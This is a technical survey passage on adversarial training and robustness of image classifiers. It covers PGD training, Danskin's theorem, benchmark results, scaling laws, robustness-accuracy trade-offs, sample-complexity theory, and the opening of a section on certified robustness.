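Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training replaces the training examples with perturbed ones, so a model that relies on fragile patterns gets a high loss. It works as follows:

1. Draw a small random batch of training examples.
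2. Attack each example using the current model's gradients, usually with several PGD steps from a random starting point.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs with their original labels, and move the parameters a little against its gradient.
4. Draw another batch and repeat.

The attack has to run again for every batch, because each update changes the model and so changes which perturbations are worst. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on the altered batch with the loss on the original one, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on the altered batch alone.

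Most of the computation goes into the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures computation in forward passes, each of which computes the network's output once. An ordinary update takes about three, one for the output and two for the gradients. An attack step takes about two, because it needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so ten steps take 20. The paper's full method takes 27, nine times as much as ordinary training, partly because it also compares the network's outputs on the original and altered images.

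### Why the gradient at the worst point is the right one

Danskin's theorem, from 1967, shows that under certain conditions training does not have to predict how the opponent will respond to each update, even though the worst perturbation depends on the parameters θ. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss the opponent can cause on one input.

If a single perturbation δ* reaches this maximum, the gradient of φ equals the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed. After a very small update, the opponent gains almost nothing by switching to a new perturbation, because δ* was already the best choice.

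The linear regression example with β = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = 1.5 and ε = 0.1 confirms this. The worst input is (0.9, 1.1), where the residual is 0.8 and the loss is 0.64. With that input held fixed, the gradient of the squared loss is −2 × 0.8 × (0.9, 1.1) = (−1.44, −1.76). Differentiating the exact worst-case formula, (|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖₁)², gives the same result. Moving β against this gradient with a step size of 0.01 lowers the worst-case loss to 0.59.

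Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a loss that varies smoothly with the parameters, but ReLU units have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues reasonably dismiss this problem, since training almost never lands exactly on a kink. The theorem also requires the true worst perturbation, and PGD may find only a local maximum. The update then lowers the loss at the perturbation PGD found, but not necessarily at the worst one.

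A failed attack can even prevent a model from learning. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the example of a one-unit ReLU network that should output 0 for the input 0. The opponent does the most damage by moving the input to 1, but an attack that starts at 0 stays there because the slope is zero. The loss at 0 is zero for any weight, so the gradient with respect to the weight is also zero and the network never improves.

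A less obvious problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. Suppose a model has two parameters and two perturbations cause the same loss, with gradient (1, 2) at the first perturbation and (1, −2) at the second. A small step of size η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by 3η, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering only the first parameter would have reduced both losses.

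Near-ties seem common, though exact ties may be rare. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, they found many separate peaks of almost equal height around each image. Latorre and colleagues therefore propose a method that considers several perturbations at once. This method improved robustness faster early in training, but they report that ordinary PGD training still works better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling a layer's activity), and that current theory cannot explain why.

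Even exact solutions don't guarantee convergence. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear classifier and an attacker who take turns making their best response may never converge, although a robust equilibrium exists. Danskin's theorem thus motivates the algorithm without guaranteeing that it will work on a network. The main reason to trust it is that, in experiments, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training.

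### Training against one step and against many

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST against FGSM with ε = 0.25. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error rate on unaltered digits fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. When the network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

The 17.9% measures resistance to the one-step attack the network trained on. Mądry and colleagues later showed how misleading such a test can be. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with a budget of 8/255, and measured its accuracy in percent.

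| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Against FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained network looks almost perfectly robust to single-step attacks but has no robustness to multi-step attacks. It is also more accurate under FGSM than without an attack, which is a warning sign of a faulty test. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and produces only a narrow range of patterns, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation, which researchers call label leaking.

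The network's training loss can also fall because the loss function curves so that the slope at the original image leads FGSM to a harmless point. The classifier with margin 0.12 − a + 0.1b − 15ab, from the discussion of PGD, is an example. FGSM raises its margin, but PGD finds an error. Training against PGD makes this less likely because PGD recomputes the slope at each step. When ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, so one-step training is reasonable.

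PGD training gave the first strong results against multi-step attacks, with 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and the 45.8% on CIFAR-10 in the table. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust classification requires larger networks. Very small networks that classified MNIST accurately after ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

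The first layer of the MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, and each one set pixels below some threshold to zero. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so a threshold removes many of the attacker's changes. Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but the resulting network misclassified every test image when attacked with PGD. Thresholds are much less useful for colour photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values. This probably explains part of the gap between the two datasets.

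### How much robustness has improved

The CIFAR-10 result held up better in later tests than the results of most other defences of its time. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard listed the 2017 network at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 model now on RobustBench, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, reaches 73.71% at the same budget of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. For ImageNet, *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a large transformer as the best model, with 59.68% at the smaller budget of 4/255. Bunzel noted in 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

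Some reports give higher records. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an addition to trained networks that suppresses small variations in their internal features. The addition raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, and Bunzel still treats these models as the most robust. Stronger attacks have since lowered the figures to 73.10% and 58.92%. Both are slightly below the original networks' scores (73.71% and 59.56%), so the apparent improvement came from a weakness in the test.

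The basic algorithm accounts for little of the progress since 2017. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) used standard adversarial training to produce a baseline, a small ResNet-18 that scored 44.28% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 2017 network. Their addition to the training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only to 47.28%.

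More data and larger networks have contributed much more. The comparisons below, from the tables of Croce and colleagues, show robust accuracy in percent.

| Images | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Additional training images, same network (2020) | 57.14 | 65.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Newer synthetic images, same network (2021 to 2023) | 66.10 | 70.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Larger network, same method (2023) | 67.31 | 70.69 |
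| CIFAR-10 | Larger network, more images and more computation (2023 to 2024) | 70.69 | 73.71 |
| ImageNet | Larger network, same method (2023) | 49.46 | 57.70 |

The gains in the table overlap, so they don't add up to the total improvement. The comparisons across years also include other changes to training. The first row gives the clearest evidence for the value of data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers now use image generators to produce millions more. Training the model that set the 2024 record took 300 million different synthetic images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

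### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how the loss changes with the size of the network and the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted several to more than 200 runs on CIFAR-10. Their simplest version has the form

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. In the full formula, B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

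The formula suggested that the previous best model was too large for its training data. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network of 267 million. With good synthetic images, the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate.

The formula predicts that even with ideal synthetic images, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the 2024 record required. This prediction may be wrong, since nobody has trained a model at anything near that scale. But even if the exact figure is off, a better algorithm or network design is a more realistic route to large gains than more computation.

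Some of the remaining error may come from the test. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the record model. On average, they classified only 64% correctly, but did considerably better on the unaltered versions. If they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

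A budget of 8/255 can therefore change what a small CIFAR-10 picture shows, at least when the attack targets a robust network. The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence, because only three people took part and the attack was designed to fool this model, not the participants or a future network that reaches the ceiling.

### Does more ordinary data help?

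The gains from synthetic images come from adversarial training on them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary models also become more robust with more training data, using 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

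At that rate, the entire range of data sizes in the study corresponds to about 13.5 points, roughly as much as one tenfold increase in model size. The two effects are hard to separate because the models with more data also tended to be larger. Data quality mattered too. Attacks succeeded least often against DINOv2-G (10.3%), which was trained on a carefully selected collection. Closely matched models trained on about 155 times as much data did no better.

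These results concern a different kind of attack from the one in the scaling laws. Zimmerli and colleagues used visible changes such as coloured masks, inserted objects, blur and artistic styles, with no limit on size and no access to the models' gradients. Resistance to these changes is weak evidence of resistance to PGD. For example, the ordinary ResNet-50 on RobustBench classifies 76.52% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and none under AutoAttack at 4/255.

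### Training for too long

More training on the same images can make a network less robust. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while falling on test images. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, call it a pathology of the standard method. The usual remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the version of the network with the highest score.

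Accuracy on unaltered inputs is a poor guide to when to stop adversarial training. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that their network's error on unaltered held-out digits had levelled off while its error on adversarial ones was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide how long to train. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied the problem in detail in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Croce and colleagues list the network from that work at 53.42% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about nine points above the 2017 network, although the newer network is also wider.

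Labels may contribute to robust overfitting. Gonçalves and colleagues cite work showing that it often results from "hard" labels, which assign 100% probability to one class. If an attack has made a picture of a cat look partly like a dog, the network can match a hard label only by learning to assign "cat" a probability of 100%, even though the picture is ambiguous. Softer labels spread some of the probability over other classes. Bartoldson and colleagues used label smoothing, a simple form of this, and also averaged the network's weights over the course of training.

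A large supply of new images also gives a model less opportunity to memorise. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on synthetic images, each shown once, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy. Image quality still matters, since the researchers' fitted curves show that overfitting starts sooner on less realistic images.

### Perturbations outside the training set

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the perturbations it is trained on, but accuracy can drop abruptly on perturbations outside that set. For example, Durgule's network trained with ε = 0.1 fell to 8.4% accuracy at ε = 0.2, and Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost accuracy sharply just beyond its training limit of ε = 0.3.

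It is less clear how robust a model is to perturbations measured in a different norm from the one used in training. The MNIST network, trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, was still fairly accurate under ℓ2 perturbations of length 4.5, which can be large enough to confuse a person. But Mądry and colleagues measured this with PGD, which relies on gradients that the network's thresholds can mask, so the true ℓ2 robustness may be lower.

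Adversarially trained networks can handle natural changes to an image, such as fog, less well than ordinary networks. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog washes out contrast across the whole image, whereas most attacks add fine patterns. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail depends more on the broad contrasts that fog removes.

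Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. Croce and colleagues report that the method helps on average across the full set of CIFAR-10 corruptions, including noise and blur. One large ℓ∞-trained network, which also had extra training data, averaged 82.82% accuracy, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network. The benefit is less clear on ImageNet, where an adversarially trained network scored 36.09% on corrupted images and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 39.48%.

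Developers can add more kinds of perturbation to the training set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) considers an opponent who may choose among several norms. The developer still has to anticipate the relevant kinds of change, and small differences can matter. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained three ResNet-50 networks on images covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks became more resistant to masks with new shapes but not to those in new colours.

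## What does robustness cost in data and accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost about eight percentage points. Better methods might remove this loss, or it might be unavoidable because robust networks have to ignore fragile patterns that help to predict the labels.

### A problem with a built-in trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, for example 10,000, that are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly on the side of the label, such as 0.02y.

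The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature away from the label, which moves the mean of the average to −0.02y and cuts its accuracy to 2.3%. The same budget hardly changes the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

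| Classifier | No attack | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both, combined for the highest clean accuracy | 99.2% | 9.8% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier's robust accuracy on this problem is at most 19 times its clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

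The factor of 19 comes from the strong feature. The attack makes the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example. If the strong feature is +1, the attacked example is indistinguishable from an unaltered −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. The attack turns 95% of the +1 examples into such inputs, but only 5% of the −1 examples look like this without an attack. A classifier has to give both groups the same answer, so each point of accuracy it gains on the small group can reduce its accuracy on the large one by 19 points.

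More data cannot help, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the probabilities exactly. The limit depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong. If that feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be 100% accurate with or without an attack. The example proves that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy can be intrinsic to a problem, but only experiments can show whether photographs contain a similar mixture of features.

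### How many examples does robust learning need?

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it may take more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes with normally distributed features. The classes have opposite means, each feature's mean is about 1 in size, and the noise is independent across features. If the noise's standard deviation is at most a constant times the fourth root of the number of features, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%.

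Suppose the data have 10,000 features with noise of standard deviation 5, and the learner multiplies its single example by the label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The weights are mostly noise, but this noise is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so its effects on the score largely cancel across features. An ℓ∞ attacker prevents this cancellation. As with any linear classifier, the attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes that sum about four times as large as it would otherwise be. Averaging several examples reduces the noise in the weights. The table shows the score in the direction of the correct class for ε = 0.25.

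| Training examples | Average score | Loss from the attack | Average score under attack | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,200 | −200 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 3,800 | 6,200 | 950 |

Trained on one example, the classifier is almost always right on unaltered inputs but right slightly less than half the time under attack. Trained on ten, it is almost always right in both cases.

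Schmidt and colleagues prove that this method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, for budgets up to 0.25 that are not too small. Doubling the budget therefore requires four times as many examples, and quadrupling the number of features requires twice as many. They also prove that no other method can do much better. If the noise is at the upper end of the permitted range and the class means are random, any algorithm with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples has a robust error rate of nearly 50%, about the same as always giving the same answer. This holds even for nonlinear classifiers and algorithms with unlimited computing power.

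The result depends heavily on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues show this with a second model, in which every feature is 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, this time roughly in proportion to d. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. On MNIST, the network of Mądry and colleagues learned such thresholds by itself. Building a threshold into the network greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robust training.

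CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%. The gap of about 50 points suggests that the network had too few training examples, although a better-designed network might have learned more from the same ones. Robust accuracy later improved when networks were trained on millions of synthetic images, which supports this explanation.

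### Guarantees for any distribution

Learning theorists also ask how many examples are enough for any data distribution. The usual answer depends on the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can label three non-collinear points in all eight ways, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear classifiers with d features have a VC dimension of d + 1.

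Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, in *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries*, extended this idea to evasion. For each classifier, they mark a point as "always wrong" if the attacker can obtain either answer by moving it within the perturbation set. Otherwise the point keeps the one answer that the classifier gives throughout the set. The adversarial VC dimension D is the largest number of labelled points on which these modified classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. To come within a of the lowest adversarial risk in the family, with probability at least 1 − b, it is enough to have a number of examples proportional to

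[D · log(D/a) + log(1/b)] / a²

Halving the tolerated excess a requires slightly more than four times as many examples, and doubling D requires slightly more than twice as many.

Cullina and colleagues prove that linear classifiers on d-dimensional inputs have an adversarial VC dimension of d + 1, the same as their ordinary VC dimension, when perturbations are bounded in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For other families of classifiers, the adversarial VC dimension can be arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one.

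This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result because the two concern different quantities. With 10,000 features, the general guarantee requires at least tens of thousands of examples, with or without an attacker, because it has to cover the hardest distributions. The Gaussian problem is so easy that one example is enough without an attacker. An attacker raises that number substantially, but it stays far below the number the general guarantee requires. The guarantee also ensures only that the learned classifier performs nearly as well as the best robust classifier in the family, which may itself be poor.

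### The exact trade-off in linear regression

Statisticians can calculate the whole trade-off for linear regression. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume independent, normally distributed features, a true linear relationship plus noise, and an ℓ2 attacker. Let R be the ordinary risk, meaning the expected squared residual. Averaging the worst-case squared loss over inputs gives the adversarial risk:

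R + 2√(2/π) · ε‖β‖₂ · √R + ε²‖β‖₂²

Each of the best compromises between the two risks is the vector of true coefficients multiplied by a single factor. The table shows three of them for true coefficients of length 1, a noise variance of 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Multiple of the true coefficients | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

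Shrinking the coefficients further raises both risks. No linear model can do better than this curve, even with unlimited data, so the trade-off is intrinsic here too. It is mild at first, since reducing the coefficients by a quarter achieves most of the possible gain in robustness and raises the ordinary risk by only 6%.

The trade-off can vanish for small budgets if the error is measured against the true linear prediction instead of the noisy outcome. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) shows that, when the features are independent with variance 1, the true coefficients remain the most robust choice up to a budget of √(2/π), or about 0.80. Between 0.80 and 1.25 the most robust coefficients shrink, and above 1.25 the most robust model always predicts zero. At a budget of 1, for true coefficients of length 1, halving them lowers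 the adversarial risk from 1 to 0.90 but raises the ordinary risk from 0 to 0.25.

With limited data, adversarial training can improve ordinary predictions. Javanmard and colleagues find that it lowers the ordinary risk when there are fewer examples than coefficients, because it restrains coefficients that would otherwise fit noise. With ten examples per coefficient, this benefit has almost gone, and larger perturbation budgets soon increase the risk. As the data grow further, adversarial training approaches the best possible tradeoff between ordinary and adversarial risk. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training also raised the clean accuracy of neural networks when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many, most clearly on MNIST.

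The robust coefficients are also harder to estimate than the true ones. Xing and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of any estimate of them shrinks no faster than the number of features divided by the number of examples, even if the outcomes contain no noise. In that case, ordinary regression can recover the true coefficients exactly. The robust coefficients also depend on how the features vary together, which the analyst has to estimate from the inputs.

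In classification, the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed inputs, depends on the norm that limits the attacker. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, derived exact accuracies for linear classifiers on two normally distributed classes. When some linear classifier can separate the training examples with enough margin to withstand the attack, training against an ℓ2 attacker does not change clean accuracy, but training against an ℓ∞ attacker reduces it. When no such classifier exists, ℓ2 training raises clean accuracy, and ℓ∞ training raises it if the allowed perturbation is small and lowers it if the allowed perturbation is large.

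### Rates for curves of unknown shape

Nonparametric regression drops the assumption that the relationship is linear and assumes only that it is smooth. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, derived the minimax rate for this problem, which describes how fast the risk of the best possible method falls in the least favourable case. The d inputs lie between 0 and 1 and are spread over the whole range, the noise has no heavy tails, and the attacker can move an input by up to ε. The risk is the expected squared difference between the worst prediction the attacker can cause and the true value at the original input. If s measures the smoothness of the true function, the best achievable risk is of the order

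ε^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The second term is the usual statistical error, which falls as the number of examples n grows. The first term comes from the attack and does not depend on n. For a function with a bounded slope (s = 1), moving the input by ε can change the true value by an amount proportional to ε, and the method cannot detect the shift. Greater smoothness does not reduce this term below ε², because even a very smooth function can be steep.

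With two inputs, s = 1 and 10,000 examples, the statistical term is 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, an attack with ε below 0.1 contributes less than that, so it does not change the order of the risk. At ε = 0.1, a hundred times as much data lowers the statistical term to 0.001 but leaves the attack term at 0.01, so more data reduces the risk only until the attack term dominates.

Peng and Yang also give a method that achieves this rate. It divides the input space into cells and fits a polynomial to the data around each cell's centre, using a neighbourhood at least about as wide as the attack. A second version adapts to unknown smoothness and attack size, and its risk is larger by at most a logarithmic factor.

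### The harm from fitting noisy data exactly

Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly, including the noise. This need not harm ordinary predictions. For example, a method can take a good smooth estimate and add a narrow spike at every training point, so that the curve passes through each noisy observation. New inputs almost never land on a spike, so the ordinary risk stays the same.

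But an attacker can move an input onto a spike. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that fitting the data exactly always adds a term to a method's adversarial risk, whatever the shape of its curve between the points. The term is the expected largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach. It depends mainly on nεᵈ, roughly the number of such points.

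- If nεᵈ is well below 1, the extra risk is proportional to it.
- If nεᵈ is about 1 or more, the risk no longer falls to zero as the data grow.
- If nεᵈ is larger than a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(nεᵈ), and a method that always predicts zero eventually does better.

With two inputs and 10,000 examples, an attack of 0.01 puts about one training point within reach. The same attack adds only about 0.0001 to the risk of a method that smooths the noise. More data raises the adversarial risk of a method that fits the data exactly, because more noisy points come within reach. In one of Peng and Yang's simulations with ε = 0.1, going from 80 to 300 examples lowered the adversarial risk of a smoothing method from 0.191 to 0.121, but raised that of an exact-fitting method from 1.233 to 2.246.

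They also trained a network on 300 examples to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the median error on unaltered test cars rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. The error under an attack of size 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Stopping early therefore mattered much more for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. The additional damage was smaller when the network used all seven predictors instead of two.

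Peng and Yang suggest that exact fitting may be a key reason why deep networks are fragile, but their theorem gives little support for this for photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nεᵈ is practically zero at ε = 8/255. Even if the images varied in only 15 dimensions, there would be almost no training points within ε of a given image. Exact fitting can still make a network fragile by making its output vary irregularly between training points, as in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, but that depends on the network and does not follow from the theorem.

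### How much accuracy do robust models give up?

The measured loss of accuracy depends on which ordinary model is the baseline. Bunzel compared each of the 186 robust models in VanillaBench with the best and the median ordinary models on public leaderboards, the best ordinary model as of the robust model's publication year, and an ordinary model with the same or a similar design. The table shows the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

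| Images and budget | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model is useful to someone who can choose any model, but it mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in model design. The last column best isolates the effect of adversarial training, although it covers only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models and 9 of the 20 models trained against ℓ2 attacks. The baselines also come from published results with different training recipes, so differences of a point or two mean little.

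The year-matched gaps are almost the same as those in the first column, because the best ordinary models appeared early. The gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed somewhat since then. On ImageNet, it fell from 25 points to under 14, as the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from about 12 points to 8 over the same period.

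No robust model matched the best ordinary one in accuracy. The closest on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ threat model was MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and was 4.3 points behind. But the best robust models were about 0.4 points more accurate than an ordinary model of the same design on ImageNet, and than one of a similar design on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 threat model.

### Could better methods avoid the trade-off?

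Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. If every distance is more than twice the budget, no attack within the budget can turn two images of different classes into the same picture. The table shows the smallest distances.

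| Images | Budget ε | Between training images | From a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for the last two collections leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. All the distances exceed twice the budget, and the MNIST distances do so even at the larger budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

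Yang and colleagues then prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an image to every class and chooses the nearest. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so its classification stays the same. The distances also change gradually as the image changes, so an accurate classifier need not have steep slopes near the data.

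The proof requires the distance to every image a class could contain, not just to those in a training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements come from finite collections and cannot guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution, but this gap is more serious than they suggest. In the example with 10,000 weak features, two random inputs from different classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.04. A sample from that problem would therefore easily pass the separation test, even though the trade-off there is provably unavoidable. Large distances between sampled images rule out one source of conflict between robustness and accuracy, but they do not show that a robust classifier can be accurate on new images.

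Their experiments are better evidence that current methods are partly responsible. The most robust training methods they tested produced the smoothest networks but left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gaps for two of these methods and improved both clean and robust test accuracy, so the networks trained without it had not reached an unavoidable limit.

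Unlabelled data can also narrow the gap. In robust self-training, one of the methods Yang and colleagues tested, an ordinary classifier labels extra images, and a second model then trains on them to be robust. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi describe an example in which one predictor performs well on both unaltered and attacked inputs, yet a trade-off still appears in finite samples. More data can remove that kind of trade-off. Xing and colleagues show theoretically that unlabelled data help in linear regression, partly because the robust coefficients depend on how the features vary together, which can be estimated without labels.

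Only some of the remaining drawbacks can be removed. Better training can reduce overfitting, and more data can make up for a small sample, although in some problems every method needs more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning. Neither can recover information that an attacker can reverse within the budget, or let an estimator determine the original value of an altered input.

For photographs, the size of that last, intrinsic loss of accuracy is unknown. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that ordinary models may beat people on some benchmarks because they use fragile patterns, in which case robust models would have to give up some accuracy. On CIFAR-10, much of the accuracy lost by early robust models was avoidable. The 2024 record model is about six points more accurate on clean images than the 2017 network, and is also far more robust. Bunzel lists ordinary wide residual networks,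 which are similar in kind to the record model, at 95–96% clean accuracy, only about two points higher.

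## Can robustness be proved?

The robust accuracies reported so far come from attacks, so a stronger attack could lower any of them. A certificate removes that risk for a particular input because it is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size, the certified radius, changes the model's answer. Unlike a failed attack, it covers perturbations that nobody has tried.

A certificate doesn't show that a model's answer is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of methods, that a model can be certified even when it is confidently wrong. If it labels a cat "dog", the certificate guarantees that small changes to the image will leave the label as "dog". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial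 Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

Linear classifiers are easy to certify, because the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is exactly |s|/‖w‖₂. When the two-pixel classifier's score, 3x₁ − 2x₂, is 0.5, the distance is 0.5/√13, or about 0.14. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers look for a value that is provably no larger than the true distance.

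### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Suppose that moving the input by an ℓ2 distance d never moves the vector of class scores by more than L·d. The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the network, and it turns the margin between the two highest scores into a certificate:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

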